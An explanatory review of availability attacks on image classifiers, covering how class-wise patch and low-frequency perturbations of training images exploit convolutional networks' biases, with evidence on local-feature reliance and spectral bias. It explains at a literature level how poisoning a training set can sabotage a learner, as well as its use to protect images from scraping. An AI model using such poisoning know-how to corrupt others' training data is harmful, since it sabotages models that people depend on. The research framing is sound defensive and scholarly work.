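# How patch and low-frequency perturbations of training images exploit the biases of convolutional networks

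## Convolution, image frequency and perturbed training data

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "truck". For most of the 2010s, the standard design was the convolutional neural network, a stack of layers that scan a picture with small filters. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers inside it, until its answers on the training images agree with their labels.

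Anyone who can alter the training images can interfere with this process by adding a *training perturbation*, a small change made to the images before the network learns from them. Papers also call it a poison or noise. If every picture of a cat carries one faint pattern and every picture of a truck carries another, the network can get the training labels right from the patterns alone and may learn very little about cats or trucks. It then fails on ordinary photographs, which don't carry these patterns.

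Many methods use a second network to calculate their perturbations. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) also tried much cruder perturbations, made of grids of randomly coloured squares or random smooth blotches. They chose these because convolutional networks seem to favour features confined to a small part of the image and gradual changes of colour across it. This leaves open whether the networks have these preferences and whether the preferences are why the patterns work.

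### Convolutional layers and inductive bias

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer places a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. The sums form a new grid called the feature map. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) illustrates this with a 3×3 greyscale image and a 2×2 filter, which fits in four positions, giving a 2×2 output. If the filter never extends past the edge, an H×W image and an m×n filter give an (H−m+1)×(W−n+1) feature map.

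A filter detects a pattern of its own size. If all four weights of a 2×2 filter are ¼, every sum is 10 on an image where every value is 10. On a checkerboard that alternates between 10 and −10 (values can be negative once the average brightness has been subtracted), each window holds two of each value, so every sum is 0. If the weights instead alternate between ¼ and −¼, every sum is 0 on the uniform image and either 10 or −10 on the checkerboard.

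A convolutional layer differs in two ways from a fully connected one, in which every unit receives every input value. Each sum depends only on a small patch of the image (local connectivity), and the same weights are used at every position (weight sharing). An object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture, as *Image as Data* (2018) points out, so one detector can be used at every position. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has only 27 weights, while one fully connected unit on a 32×32 colour image has 3,072. According to the survey *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), the convolution is normally followed by a non-linear step and then a pooling step, which summarises neighbouring sums. Units in deeper layers draw on wider regions, so the network's final decision need not be local even though each step is.

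This design builds in the assumption that small patterns such as edges and textures matter in much the same way all over an image. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define *inductive bias* as the set of assumptions that influence which solutions a model can learn and how readily it learns them. They trace it to the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation procedure. In theory a large enough network can approximate any function, but inductive bias affects what a finite network tends to learn from finite data.

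In a toy example, they trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved elsewhere. They add that a convolutional network could not rely on position in this way "by design", but elsewhere in the paper they make the safer claim that convolution makes location harder to use. A network can also have local connectivity without weight sharing. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) analyses networks that keep the small patches but give each position its own weights, to argue that the patches alone are the essential ingredient in its theory of why convolutional networks generalise.

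### Image frequency

A clear sky changes slowly from one side of a photograph to the other, while fur or gravel changes from pixel to pixel. *Image frequency* puts a number on this difference. The usual tool here is the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. In the form that Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, give for a d×d image X, the coefficients V are

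$$V_{a,b}=N_a N_b\sum_{r=0}^{d-1}\sum_{c=0}^{d-1}X_{r,c}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2r+1)a}{2d}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2c+1)b}{2d}$$

with $N_0=\sqrt{1/d}$ and $N_k=\sqrt{2/d}$ for every other index k. The indices r and c give a pixel's row and column. The indices a and b count how many half-waves fit down and across the image, so small values of a and b mean low frequency. For a colour image, the transform applies to red, green and blue separately.

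Take d = 2, the smallest useful case, where both N₀² and the cosine products come to ½ and N₁ is 1.

| Block | Pixel values | V₀₀ | V₀₁ | V₁₀ | V₁₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10, 10 / 10, 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard | 10, −10 / −10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

For the uniform block, V₀₀ is half of 10+10+10+10. For the checkerboard those four values cancel, but in V₁₁ the cosine products alternate in sign along with the pixels, and the terms add up to 5+5+5+5. All of the uniform block therefore sits in the lowest coefficient and all of the checkerboard in the highest. (On larger grids the split is less clean: a 4×4 checkerboard has about 73% of its squared size in the highest coefficient and the rest in others.)

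The transform is reversible, so one can filter an image by computing the coefficients, setting the unwanted ones to zero and transforming back. A *low-pass filter* keeps the slow variations and removes the fine detail. If it keeps only V₀₀, it leaves the uniform block above unchanged and turns the checkerboard into zeros. These results match those of the convolution with four weights of ¼, because blurring is itself a convolution.

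*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) uses such masks to keep only the low, middle, high or randomly chosen coefficients of a perturbation. Comparing the results separates the effect of low frequency from the effect of having fewer coefficients. For images 299 pixels wide, the lowest 128×128 coefficients are about 18% of the total. Guo and colleagues use the same transform to generate smooth random noise. They fill the top-left corner of the coefficient grid with random numbers, set the rest to zero and invert the transform.

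The JPEG format has long relied on the fact that low frequencies carry most of the information that identifies a photograph's content. Guo and colleagues conjecture from this that convolutional networks probably also respond most to low frequencies. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) starts from the opposite premise, that deep networks tend to capture more of the high-frequency part of an image.

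### How large a perturbation may be

Researchers limit the size of a perturbation because one that ruined the images for people would be of little use. The largest size they allow is the *perturbation budget*. They measure size by one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. With a budget of ε, a perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in the chosen norm.

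The most common limit on a perturbation is an L-infinity norm of 8/255, which means that no colour value changes by more than eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Huang and colleagues take this limit from earlier work on adversarial examples (images altered slightly so that a trained network misclassifies them) and, like much of the field, treat changes of that size as invisible.

Limits on the L2 and L-infinity norms allow different patterns. On a 32×32 colour image with values between 0 and 1, a perturbation that changes each of the 3,072 values by 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white has almost the same L2 norm, 1.73, but its L-infinity norm is 1, about thirty times the usual limit of 8/255. Neither norm measures frequency. The uniform block and the checkerboard have the same L-infinity norm, 10, and the same L2 norm, 20, although they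 look clearly different.

Perturbations also differ in how many images share them. A *class-wise* perturbation applies one pattern to all images of a class, so image xᵢ with label yᵢ becomes xᵢ + δ_{yᵢ}. A *sample-wise* perturbation gives each image its own pattern, so xᵢ becomes xᵢ + δᵢ. Class-wise patterns correlate with the label by construction and are easy to make, but Huang and colleagues warn that they are more easily exposed.

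### The availability setting

An *availability attack* perturbs a training set so that a network trained on it does badly on clean data in general. A backdoor attack, by contrast, leaves a network that works normally until a chosen trigger appears. The name "availability attack" comes from computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy, sorts attacks by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy, according to the OECD's summary.

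Most papers on the subject present this attack as a form of protection. Huang and colleagues wanted people to be able to post selfies that look normal but are useless to companies that scrape them for training, and they named such images *unlearnable examples*. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) considered how social media firms could perturb users' pictures before displaying them, to protect both the users' privacy and the firms' own advantage over competitors. In *SoK*, a review of 187 works, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) linked this protective aim to European and Californian law on data protection and deletion.

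A saboteur can also use the method by planting perturbed images where an automatic scraper will collect them, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues start from that threat. The ethics statement of *When Priors Backfire* (2026) acknowledges that its technique could serve adversarial purposes. The terminology is confusing because the method can be used for both protection and attack. Huang's paper calls the person who perturbs the images the "defender", while Fowl's uses "poisoner" or "attacker". The terms "perturber" and "learner" are neutral.

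The perturber controls the images, within the budget, up to the moment of release. The labels stay correct, so a cat is still labelled as a cat. The learner chooses the network, its starting weights and the training procedure, and the perturber knows none of these in advance. Fowl and colleagues write the perturber's task as an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\mathcal L(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_\theta\sum_{i}\mathcal L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

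Here F is the network, θ its weights, 𝓛 the loss and 𝒮 the set of perturbations within the budget. In the right-hand part, the learner picks the weights that minimize the loss on the perturbed training images. In the left-hand part, the perturber tries to make those same weights give the highest loss on clean images from the distribution 𝒟. The perturbation succeeds if the trained network has low accuracy on a clean test set.

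For simple models the inner problem has an exact solution. For a deep network, Fowl and colleagues explain, a single improvement to δ would require working backwards through an entire training run, which is intractable. Perturbers therefore use approximations, often with a *surrogate network*, which they train to compute perturbations meant for other people's networks. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) distinguishes these methods from heuristic ones, which plant a misleading regularity directly. Random coloured squares and low-frequency noise are heuristic perturbations and can be made without training a network.

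The effect of the perturbations depends heavily on how much of the training set the perturber controls. Huang and colleagues assume access only to the data owner's portion, but in their main comparisons they perturb the whole training set, as do Fowl and colleagues. This setup fits a platform that holds all the pictures better than a single user who posts a few. When Fowl and colleagues perturbed only part of the data, the network did about as well as if it had been trained on the clean remainder alone. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, go further, saying that the effect disappears once clean images are mixed with the perturbed ones and that such mixtures are common in real use. Their method tries to preserve the effect in these mixtures.

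### Shortcuts

In the wider literature, this kind of misleading regularity is called a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the network is meant for. Geirhos and colleagues gathered many accidental cases. Networks that recognise cows on pasture fail on cows at the beach, because grass predicted "cow" well enough in training. A classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to help make its predictions.

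Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. Some rules fit the training images, fewer also work on new images from the same source, and fewer still work when conditions change. A shortcut works on new images from the same source but fails when conditions change, so ordinary benchmarks often miss it. Geirhos and colleagues also give possible reasons why a network might learn a shortcut. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function, encourages the network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual optimisation methods are biased towards simple functions.

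A training perturbation produces this effect deliberately. Only the training images carry the pattern, so conditions change when the network is tested on clean images. Someone who trains on scraped images and holds some out for validation may not notice the problem, because with class-wise noise the held-out images carry the same patterns and the network will classify them well.

### CIFAR-10 and the two accuracies

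Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, divided evenly among ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). The usual model is a ResNet-18, an eighteen-layer convolutional network with connections that skip some layers. Trained on clean images, it classifies 94.56% of the test images correctly in Fowl's experiments and 94.77% to 94.95% in Huang's, compared with 10% for random guessing.

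A perturbation's size alone does little to reduce accuracy. Fowl and colleagues still measured 90.52% accuracy with random noise at a budget of 8/255, and Huang and colleagues also found the network robust to random noise drawn separately for each image. When a perturbation brings accuracy close to 10%, the cause must be how its values are arranged across the image and across the classes.

Training proceeds in epochs, each a single pass through all the training images, and accuracy on clean images can rise and then collapse during training. *Final test accuracy* is the accuracy after the last epoch, and *peak test accuracy* is the highest accuracy at any epoch. The two can differ by tens of percentage points. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue for judging perturbations by peak accuracy, since a learner may stop training early. However, the learner needs some clean test images to know when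 to stop, so peak accuracy applies to a learner who has them, while final accuracy applies to one who trains to the end regardless.

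## Evidence from 2018 onwards that convolutional networks rely on local features

The claim that convolutional networks favour local features can mean that small patches of an image hold enough information to classify it, that trained networks depend on such patches, or that networks learn local patterns earlier in training than patterns spread across the image. An experiment can support one of these claims without bearing on the others. The third matters most to anyone who plants a pattern in training images, because the network has to learn that pattern before it learns the content of the images, but researchers have tested it least.

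### Why small, repeated patterns are easy to detect

A unit in a first layer of 3×3 filters depends on a 3×3 block of pixels. A unit in the second layer combines a 3×3 block of first-layer sums. The windows behind those sums overlap, each starting one pixel further along, so together they cover 5×5 pixels. The region of the image that can affect a unit is its *receptive field*, and each further layer of this kind widens it by two pixels. In general, the width after n layers is

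$$r_n=1+\sum_{l=1}^{n}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

where k_l is the filter width in layer l and s_i is the stride, the number of positions by which layer i shifts its filter at each step. With 3×3 filters and a stride of 1, the formula gives 2n+1. A stride of 2 doubles what every later layer adds. A 1×1 filter adds nothing, because k−1 is then zero.

Sixteen stacked 3×3 convolutional layers with stride 1 have a receptive field 33 pixels wide, slightly more than the width of a CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-18 has seventeen convolutional layers on its main path, so its last units can respond to the whole image. However, the pixels in a receptive field don't all have the same influence. If all the weights in two 3×3 layers are equal, the centre pixel of the 5×5 field reaches the second-layer unit by nine paths and each corner pixel by only one. Training can change this, but in a randomly initialised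 network, the pixels near the centre of each field tend to have most of the influence.

Repeating a pattern makes it even easier to detect. After its last convolution, a ResNet averages each feature map over all positions. If a filter gives the response *a* wherever its pattern occurs, one copy of the pattern on an 8×8 feature map raises the average by *a*/64, while a copy at every position raises it by *a*. Averaging also reduces the variation caused by the rest of the picture. If that variation has standard deviation σ at each position and is independent between positions, the average has standard deviation σ/8. (Neighbouring responses to a real photograph are correlated, so the actual reduction is smaller.) A single small filter can therefore detect a repeated pattern even if it is too faint to make out easily at any one position. To detect the outline of a cat, a network has to combine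 distant parts in the right arrangement, for cats of many sizes and poses.

### Small patches are enough for ImageNet

Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, usually at 224×224 pixels. Researchers often report top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true category is among the network's five most probable ones.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that classify images using only small patches. They took ResNet-50, a fifty-layer relative of ResNet-18, and replaced many of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which don't enlarge the receptive field. The resulting "BagNets" have receptive fields of 9, 17 or 33 pixels. A BagNet turns each patch into 2,048 numbers, uses these to compute a score for each category, and averages the scores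 over all patches. Because the average doesn't depend on where the patches are, an image of five loose wheels would score higher for "bike" than a photograph of a complete bicycle.

The BagNets reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, each about 0.6% of the image's area. The lower figure matches AlexNet, the network that made deep learning the standard approach to ImageNet. Some of the most useful patches had little to do with the object. For example, the BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

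This result depends on the photographs as well as the networks. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced Stylized-ImageNet in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Each picture in this version of ImageNet keeps its outlines but takes its surface detail from a randomly chosen painting. The table gives top-5 accuracy for networks that they trained and tested on the same dataset.

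| Network | Limit on receptive field | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none imposed | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Local cues are enough to classify images as long as surface detail correlates with the category, but they work much less well when it doesn't. A class-wise perturbation deliberately creates this correlation.

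### What trained networks depend on

Brendel and Bethge argue that ordinary networks behave much like BagNets, although without the BagNets' restriction they could solve ImageNet in some other way. The evidence is strongest for VGG-16, an older sixteen-layer design. Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with an algorithm that destroys the overall shape but preserves statistics of a network's hidden layers. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the images hard to recognise. The test is favourable to VGG-16, since the algorithm preserves the kind of information such a network computes, and it doesn't work for ResNets.

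They also masked patches one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, if the patches are far enough apart, the drops in class score from masking each one add up exactly to the drop from masking them all. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks deviated more, so they resemble BagNets less.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, used black silhouettes to remove texture. They chose six (a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin) that VGG-19, a nineteen-layer network, already had among its top five answers. When they rearranged the parts of each object but kept most of the local edges, five of the six correct labels stayed in the top five. People who saw the scrambled objects for one second named only 23% of them. The researchers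 then kept the overall shape and cut a sawtooth edge into the outline. People named 92% of these objects, but none of the correct labels were in VGG-19's top five, and they ranked 96th on average.

The experiment was small, with only six silhouettes and one network. Scrambling also reduced the probability of the correct label, which was on average 2.26 times as high before scrambling as after it, and the top-five count does not show this drop. The sawtooth edges introduced new local cues as well as removing the original ones. The network's answers included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, presumably because the jagged outline resembled curly fur. The experiment is good evidence that local contours can override overall shape, but weaker evidence for the paper's stronger claim that such networks have no access to overall shape at all.

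Geirhos's team compared reliance on texture and shape on a larger scale. They used style transfer, which applies the texture of one image to another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks assigned each image to one of sixteen categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% of AlexNet's, 22.1% of ResNet-50's and 17.2% of VGG-16's.

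The *shape bias* is the percentage of shape matches among answers that match either an image's shape or its texture, so it excludes answers that match neither. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), a ResNet-50 gave the shape's category for 11.7% of the images and the texture's for 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7/(11.7+48.4), or 19.5%. Its answers for the remaining 40% or so matched neither.

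Training data can reverse the preference without any change to the architecture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, its shape bias rose to 81%. Hermann and colleagues needed no paintings. They changed the *augmentation*, the random alterations that a training procedure makes to each image. The standard procedure crops out a random piece that may be as small as 8% of the picture, which often removes the object's outline. A ResNet-50 trained on central crops instead had a shape bias of 28.4%. Starting again from the random-crop network, they added one change after another:

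| Training, with changes added cumulatively | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Random noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Stronger augmentation | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as many epochs | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The gain in shape bias came with a drop of more than five points in ordinary accuracy. Another test replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, an operation whose weights depend on the content of the image as well as on position. The shape bias was 20.2%, close to the 23.2% of the matching convolutional network. The attention layers still worked on small 7×7 neighbourhoods, so this comparison can't rule out locality as a cause of the low shape bias.

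A network that prefers texture can still retain shape information until its last layers. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden layers of networks already trained on ImageNet. The classifiers for AlexNet's final convolutional layer identified the shape of a conflict image 77.9% of the time and its texture 65.6% of the time. Accuracy for shape then fell through the network's last layers.

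In a perturbed training set, both the picture and the pattern predict the label. The nearest parallel in this literature is a much simpler experiment by Baker, Lu and colleagues. *Local features and global shape information in object classification* (2020) describes how they retrained AlexNet to tell outlines of circles from outlines of squares. The overall shape distinguishes the two, but so does any short stretch of the outline, since only circles are curved and only squares have corners. They then tested the network on squares built from small curves and circles built from small corners. It classified the shapes by their local elements in six of eight cases. The two exceptions were circles whose corners were so small that they may have blended into a curve.

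The researchers then retrained the network on circles and squares made of straight edges, squiggles, clouds or stars, so that the local elements no longer predicted the answer. AlexNet then classified six of the eight test figures by overall shape, and VGG-19 classified four that way. In the final experiment, AlexNet was still insensitive to how the elements were arranged, so it had probably learned some other cue that happened to agree with the overall shape. The first half of the study matters more for designing perturbations, because it shows that a network relied on the local cue when both cues were equally reliable. However, AlexNet had already been trained on ImageNet, and allowing all its weights to change barely changed the result.

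### Texture or local shape?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the conflict test. The test doesn't isolate texture, because the supposed texture in its images also includes colour and pieces of contour. This texture fills the background as well as the object, so a network that pools local responses over the image will receive far more evidence for the texture's category. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape. More generally, a cue can determine the network's answer in a conflict because it is prominent, even if the network depends on other cues in ordinary pictures.

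The objection about the background is serious for the comparison between people and networks, but it matters much less for training perturbations, because a pattern that covers the whole image benefits from this pooling.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of creating conflicts between cues. They used 800 images in sixteen categories and showed them to twenty people for 200 milliseconds each. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3×3 grid of tiles and shuffled them. For local shape, they used a 6×6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but spares strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

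| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |

Disrupting local shape hurt the basic ResNet-50 far more than removing texture did, and a separate analysis found the same ranking in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The paper concludes that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

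The treatments differed in strength, which makes that ranking less reliable. By the paper's measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the fine detail, while the 6×6 shuffle reduced both measures of edge structure to 15–21% of their original values. Shuffling also adds artificial seams. When the researchers drew the seams of an 8×8 shuffle over an otherwise intact image, the basic ResNet-50's score fell to 54%, compared with 7% for the full shuffle. Seams alone therefore explain a good part of the loss. The paper acknowledges that suppressing a cue only weakens it and can leave artefacts.

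The findings are nevertheless compatible with the BagNet results. A 6×6 grid divides a 224-pixel image into tiles about 37 pixels wide. Only 2% to 3% of the possible positions for a 33-pixel window lie wholly inside one tile, so shuffling the tiles breaks up nearly everything that a BagNet-33 could use. With a 3×3 grid, more than 40% of the windows remain intact. A network that depended on features a few dozen pixels wide would do badly with the 6×6 grid and fairly well with the 3×3 grid, as the basic ResNet-50 did. The findings of Burgert and colleagues therefore weaken the evidence that networks rely on texture in particular, but leave the evidence that they rely on local features largely intact.

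These results are stronger evidence against the idea that convolution determines the preference for local features. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, yet modern training raised the score under local disruption from 28% to 62%, close to that of ViT, which uses attention instead of convolution. Modern training often blanks out or swaps parts of images, so these networks may have had some practice with similar damage. EfficientNet, also a convolutional network, scored 24% despite a more elaborate training procedure. The kind of training image also matters. ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

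None of these experiments used CIFAR-10, whose images are smaller than a single 33-pixel patch. A 37-pixel tile would correspond to about five pixels in CIFAR-10, but this assumes that the scale of useful features shrinks in proportion to the image.

### Little evidence that local cues come first

The tests of dependence above were all run on trained networks, so they can't show which cue a network learned first. The most direct evidence on learning speed comes from Hermann and colleagues, and it doesn't suggest that networks learn local cues faster. They used Navon figures, which are large letters built from many copies of a different small letter. The large letter stands for shape and the small one for texture, and both come from the same alphabet, so the two tasks differ only in scale. The researchers trained some networks to name the large letter and others to name the small one, using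 between 5% and 100% of the training images.

AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer images and less time to learn the large letter. The paper therefore attributes texture bias to ImageNet training rather than to the inductive bias of convolutional networks. The researchers found two other sets of images harder to interpret, because nobody knows how accurately a perfect classifier could recover shape or texture from them.

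The 2020 circle-and-square experiments give rougher evidence. When all of AlexNet's weights could change, training took 1,620 steps on plain outlines and 1,070 on images where only the overall shape predicted the answer. When only the last layer could change, the order reversed, with 1,030 steps on plain outlines and 1,850 on the overall-shape images. These counts are a poor measure of learning speed because training stopped once the error on held-out images had risen several times in a row.

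Neither study trained a network on two competing cues and recorded which one it learned first. In the Navon experiment, only one letter predicted the label at a time, whereas a perturbed cat image contains a cat and a cat-specific pattern, both of which predict the label. The Navon result shows that a convolutional network can quickly learn a large-scale feature when the label depends on it, but not what happens when a small repeated pattern predicts the label equally well.

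## Evidence from 2017 onwards on which image frequencies networks learn, and in what order

People who say neural networks have a "low-frequency bias" may mean that networks first learn functions whose output changes slowly as the input changes, or that networks favour gradual changes of colour across an image. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, call the first *response frequency* and the second *image frequency*, and apply their principle only to response frequency. Low-frequency noise is low in image frequency, but much of the best evidence about learning order concerns response frequency.

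Neither preference implies the other. Images can be made by adding the 2×2 uniform block and checkerboard described earlier in varying amounts. The coefficient V₀₀ then measures brightness, and V₁₁ measures the strength of the checkerboard. If the correct output is V₁₁, it depends only on the highest image frequency, but the function is a straight line. An output of sin(10V₀₀) depends only on the lowest image frequency but oscillates rapidly as the image gets brighter. A network that learns slowly varying functions first would learn V₁₁ before sin(10V₀₀).

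A fully connected network can be strongly biased in response frequency without being biased in image frequency. If its random starting weights favour no direction and it learns by plain gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce the error), nothing in the network distinguishes V₀₀ from V₁₁. Any preference between them must then come from the images or from extra structure such as convolution and pooling.

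### Slowly varying functions first

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a fully connected network on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies of 5 to 50. The network learned the lower frequencies first, even when amplitude increased with frequency, from 0.1 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. They call this tendency *spectral bias*. One of their explanations is that rapid changes in output require large weights, which gradient descent builds up gradually.

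Another experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and added a wave to the target values while leaving the images unchanged. A low-frequency wave harmed performance on held-out images because the network fitted it easily. With a high-frequency wave, the network fitted the true labels first and the wave later, so the error on held-out images fell early in training and then rose.

Xu and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 labels into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. The low-frequency part at each image was a weighted average of the labels of similar images, and the high-frequency part was the remainder. In both a small convolutional network and VGG-16, the error on the low-frequency part fell much faster. Similarity was measured by the distance between whole images, so the result concerns response frequency rather than image frequency.

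The theory relies on very wide networks, whose behaviour during training simplifies. With squared error, the network's error splits into separate components, each of which shrinks at its own rate:

$$e_j(t)=e_j(0)\,e^{-\lambda_j t}$$

The rates λ_j are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the kernel, which records how much a training step on one image changes the output for another. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved that smoother components are easier to learn when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, which photographs are not. *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (2026) establishes that the lower of two frequencies is learned first only for pairs that meet stated conditions.

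Some work treats the two kinds of frequency as closely related. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) applies the low-to-high principle to both. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures a network's preference for simple functions by the share of its sensitivity that falls in the lowest quarter of the image-frequency range. By that measure, the checkerboard rule above would show no simplicity bias, even though it is linear.

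In practice, however, spectral bias is connected to image frequencies. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found spectral bias in modern classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found it was sensitive to the low image frequencies that dominate photographs.

### The energy of natural images

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, draw on older research showing that the power of natural images falls with frequency w roughly as

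$$P(w)\propto\frac{1}{|w|^{2-\eta}}$$

where η varies with the type of image but is usually small. If η is zero, a wave with eight times the frequency has 1/64 of the power.

The statistics of photographs alone can produce a preference for low frequencies. Suppose a model only takes a weighted sum of the pixels, and the variation in its training photographs splits into uncorrelated waves. The model then learns each wave j at a rate λ_j proportional to the photographs' variance along that wave. If variance falls with the square of frequency, reducing the error by a given factor takes 64 times as long for a wave with eight times the frequency of another. The model has no convolution or pooling, so this delay comes entirely from the data.

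The calculation doesn't extend to patterns added to the images. A class-wise pattern of fixed size creates the same difference between classes at any frequency, but natural images vary much less at high frequencies than at low ones. In this simple model, a faint high-frequency pattern would therefore separate the classes more cleanly than a low-frequency pattern of the same size. If convolutional networks learn added low-frequency patterns especially well, the power law alone doesn't explain why.

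### Training and testing on filtered images

Jo and Bengio asked whether networks learn objects or only the statistics of the images that contain them. They made two altered versions of CIFAR-10 in which people could still recognise the objects. Both versions used the Fourier transform, which, like the cosine transform, rewrites an image as a sum of waves. In the low-pass version, they kept only the Fourier coefficients within a radius of 11 from zero frequency, about 37% of the total. In the other, they deleted a random 10% of the coefficients, the same ones for every image. The table gives the test errors of a 200-layer ResNet.

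| Training images | Error on unfiltered images | Error on low-pass images | Error on randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low-pass | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

The network trained on low-pass images did almost as well on ordinary photographs as the one trained on ordinary photographs, so low frequencies hold most of what a network needs. But the second network made over four times as many errors when fine detail was removed, so it had learned to use detail it could have done without. A 92-layer network gave similar results. The gap was smaller for photographed house numbers, where the error rose from 1.88% to 8.31% even though the low-pass filter kept only about 6% of the coefficients.

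In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on either the low or the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images, separated at a radius in frequency space, and tested it on the original images.

| Radius | Accuracy after training on low frequencies | Accuracy after training on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
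| 4 | 61.67% | 20.02% |
| 8 | 71.54% | 9.20% |
| 12 | 75.16% | 9.97% |
| 16 | 77.14% | 12.81% |

A radius of 4 keeps only about 5% of the coefficients, so a score of 61.67% is impressive. The low scores in the last column are harder to interpret, because the test images contained strong low frequencies that were absent from the training images. These networks classified 94% to 99% of their training images correctly. Their low test scores could mean that fine detail doesn't generalise to new images, or only that the unfamiliar low frequencies disrupted the networks. The paper also shows eight selected test images that an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high frequencies alone but wrongly from the low frequencies alone. The low-frequency versions looked almost unchanged to people.

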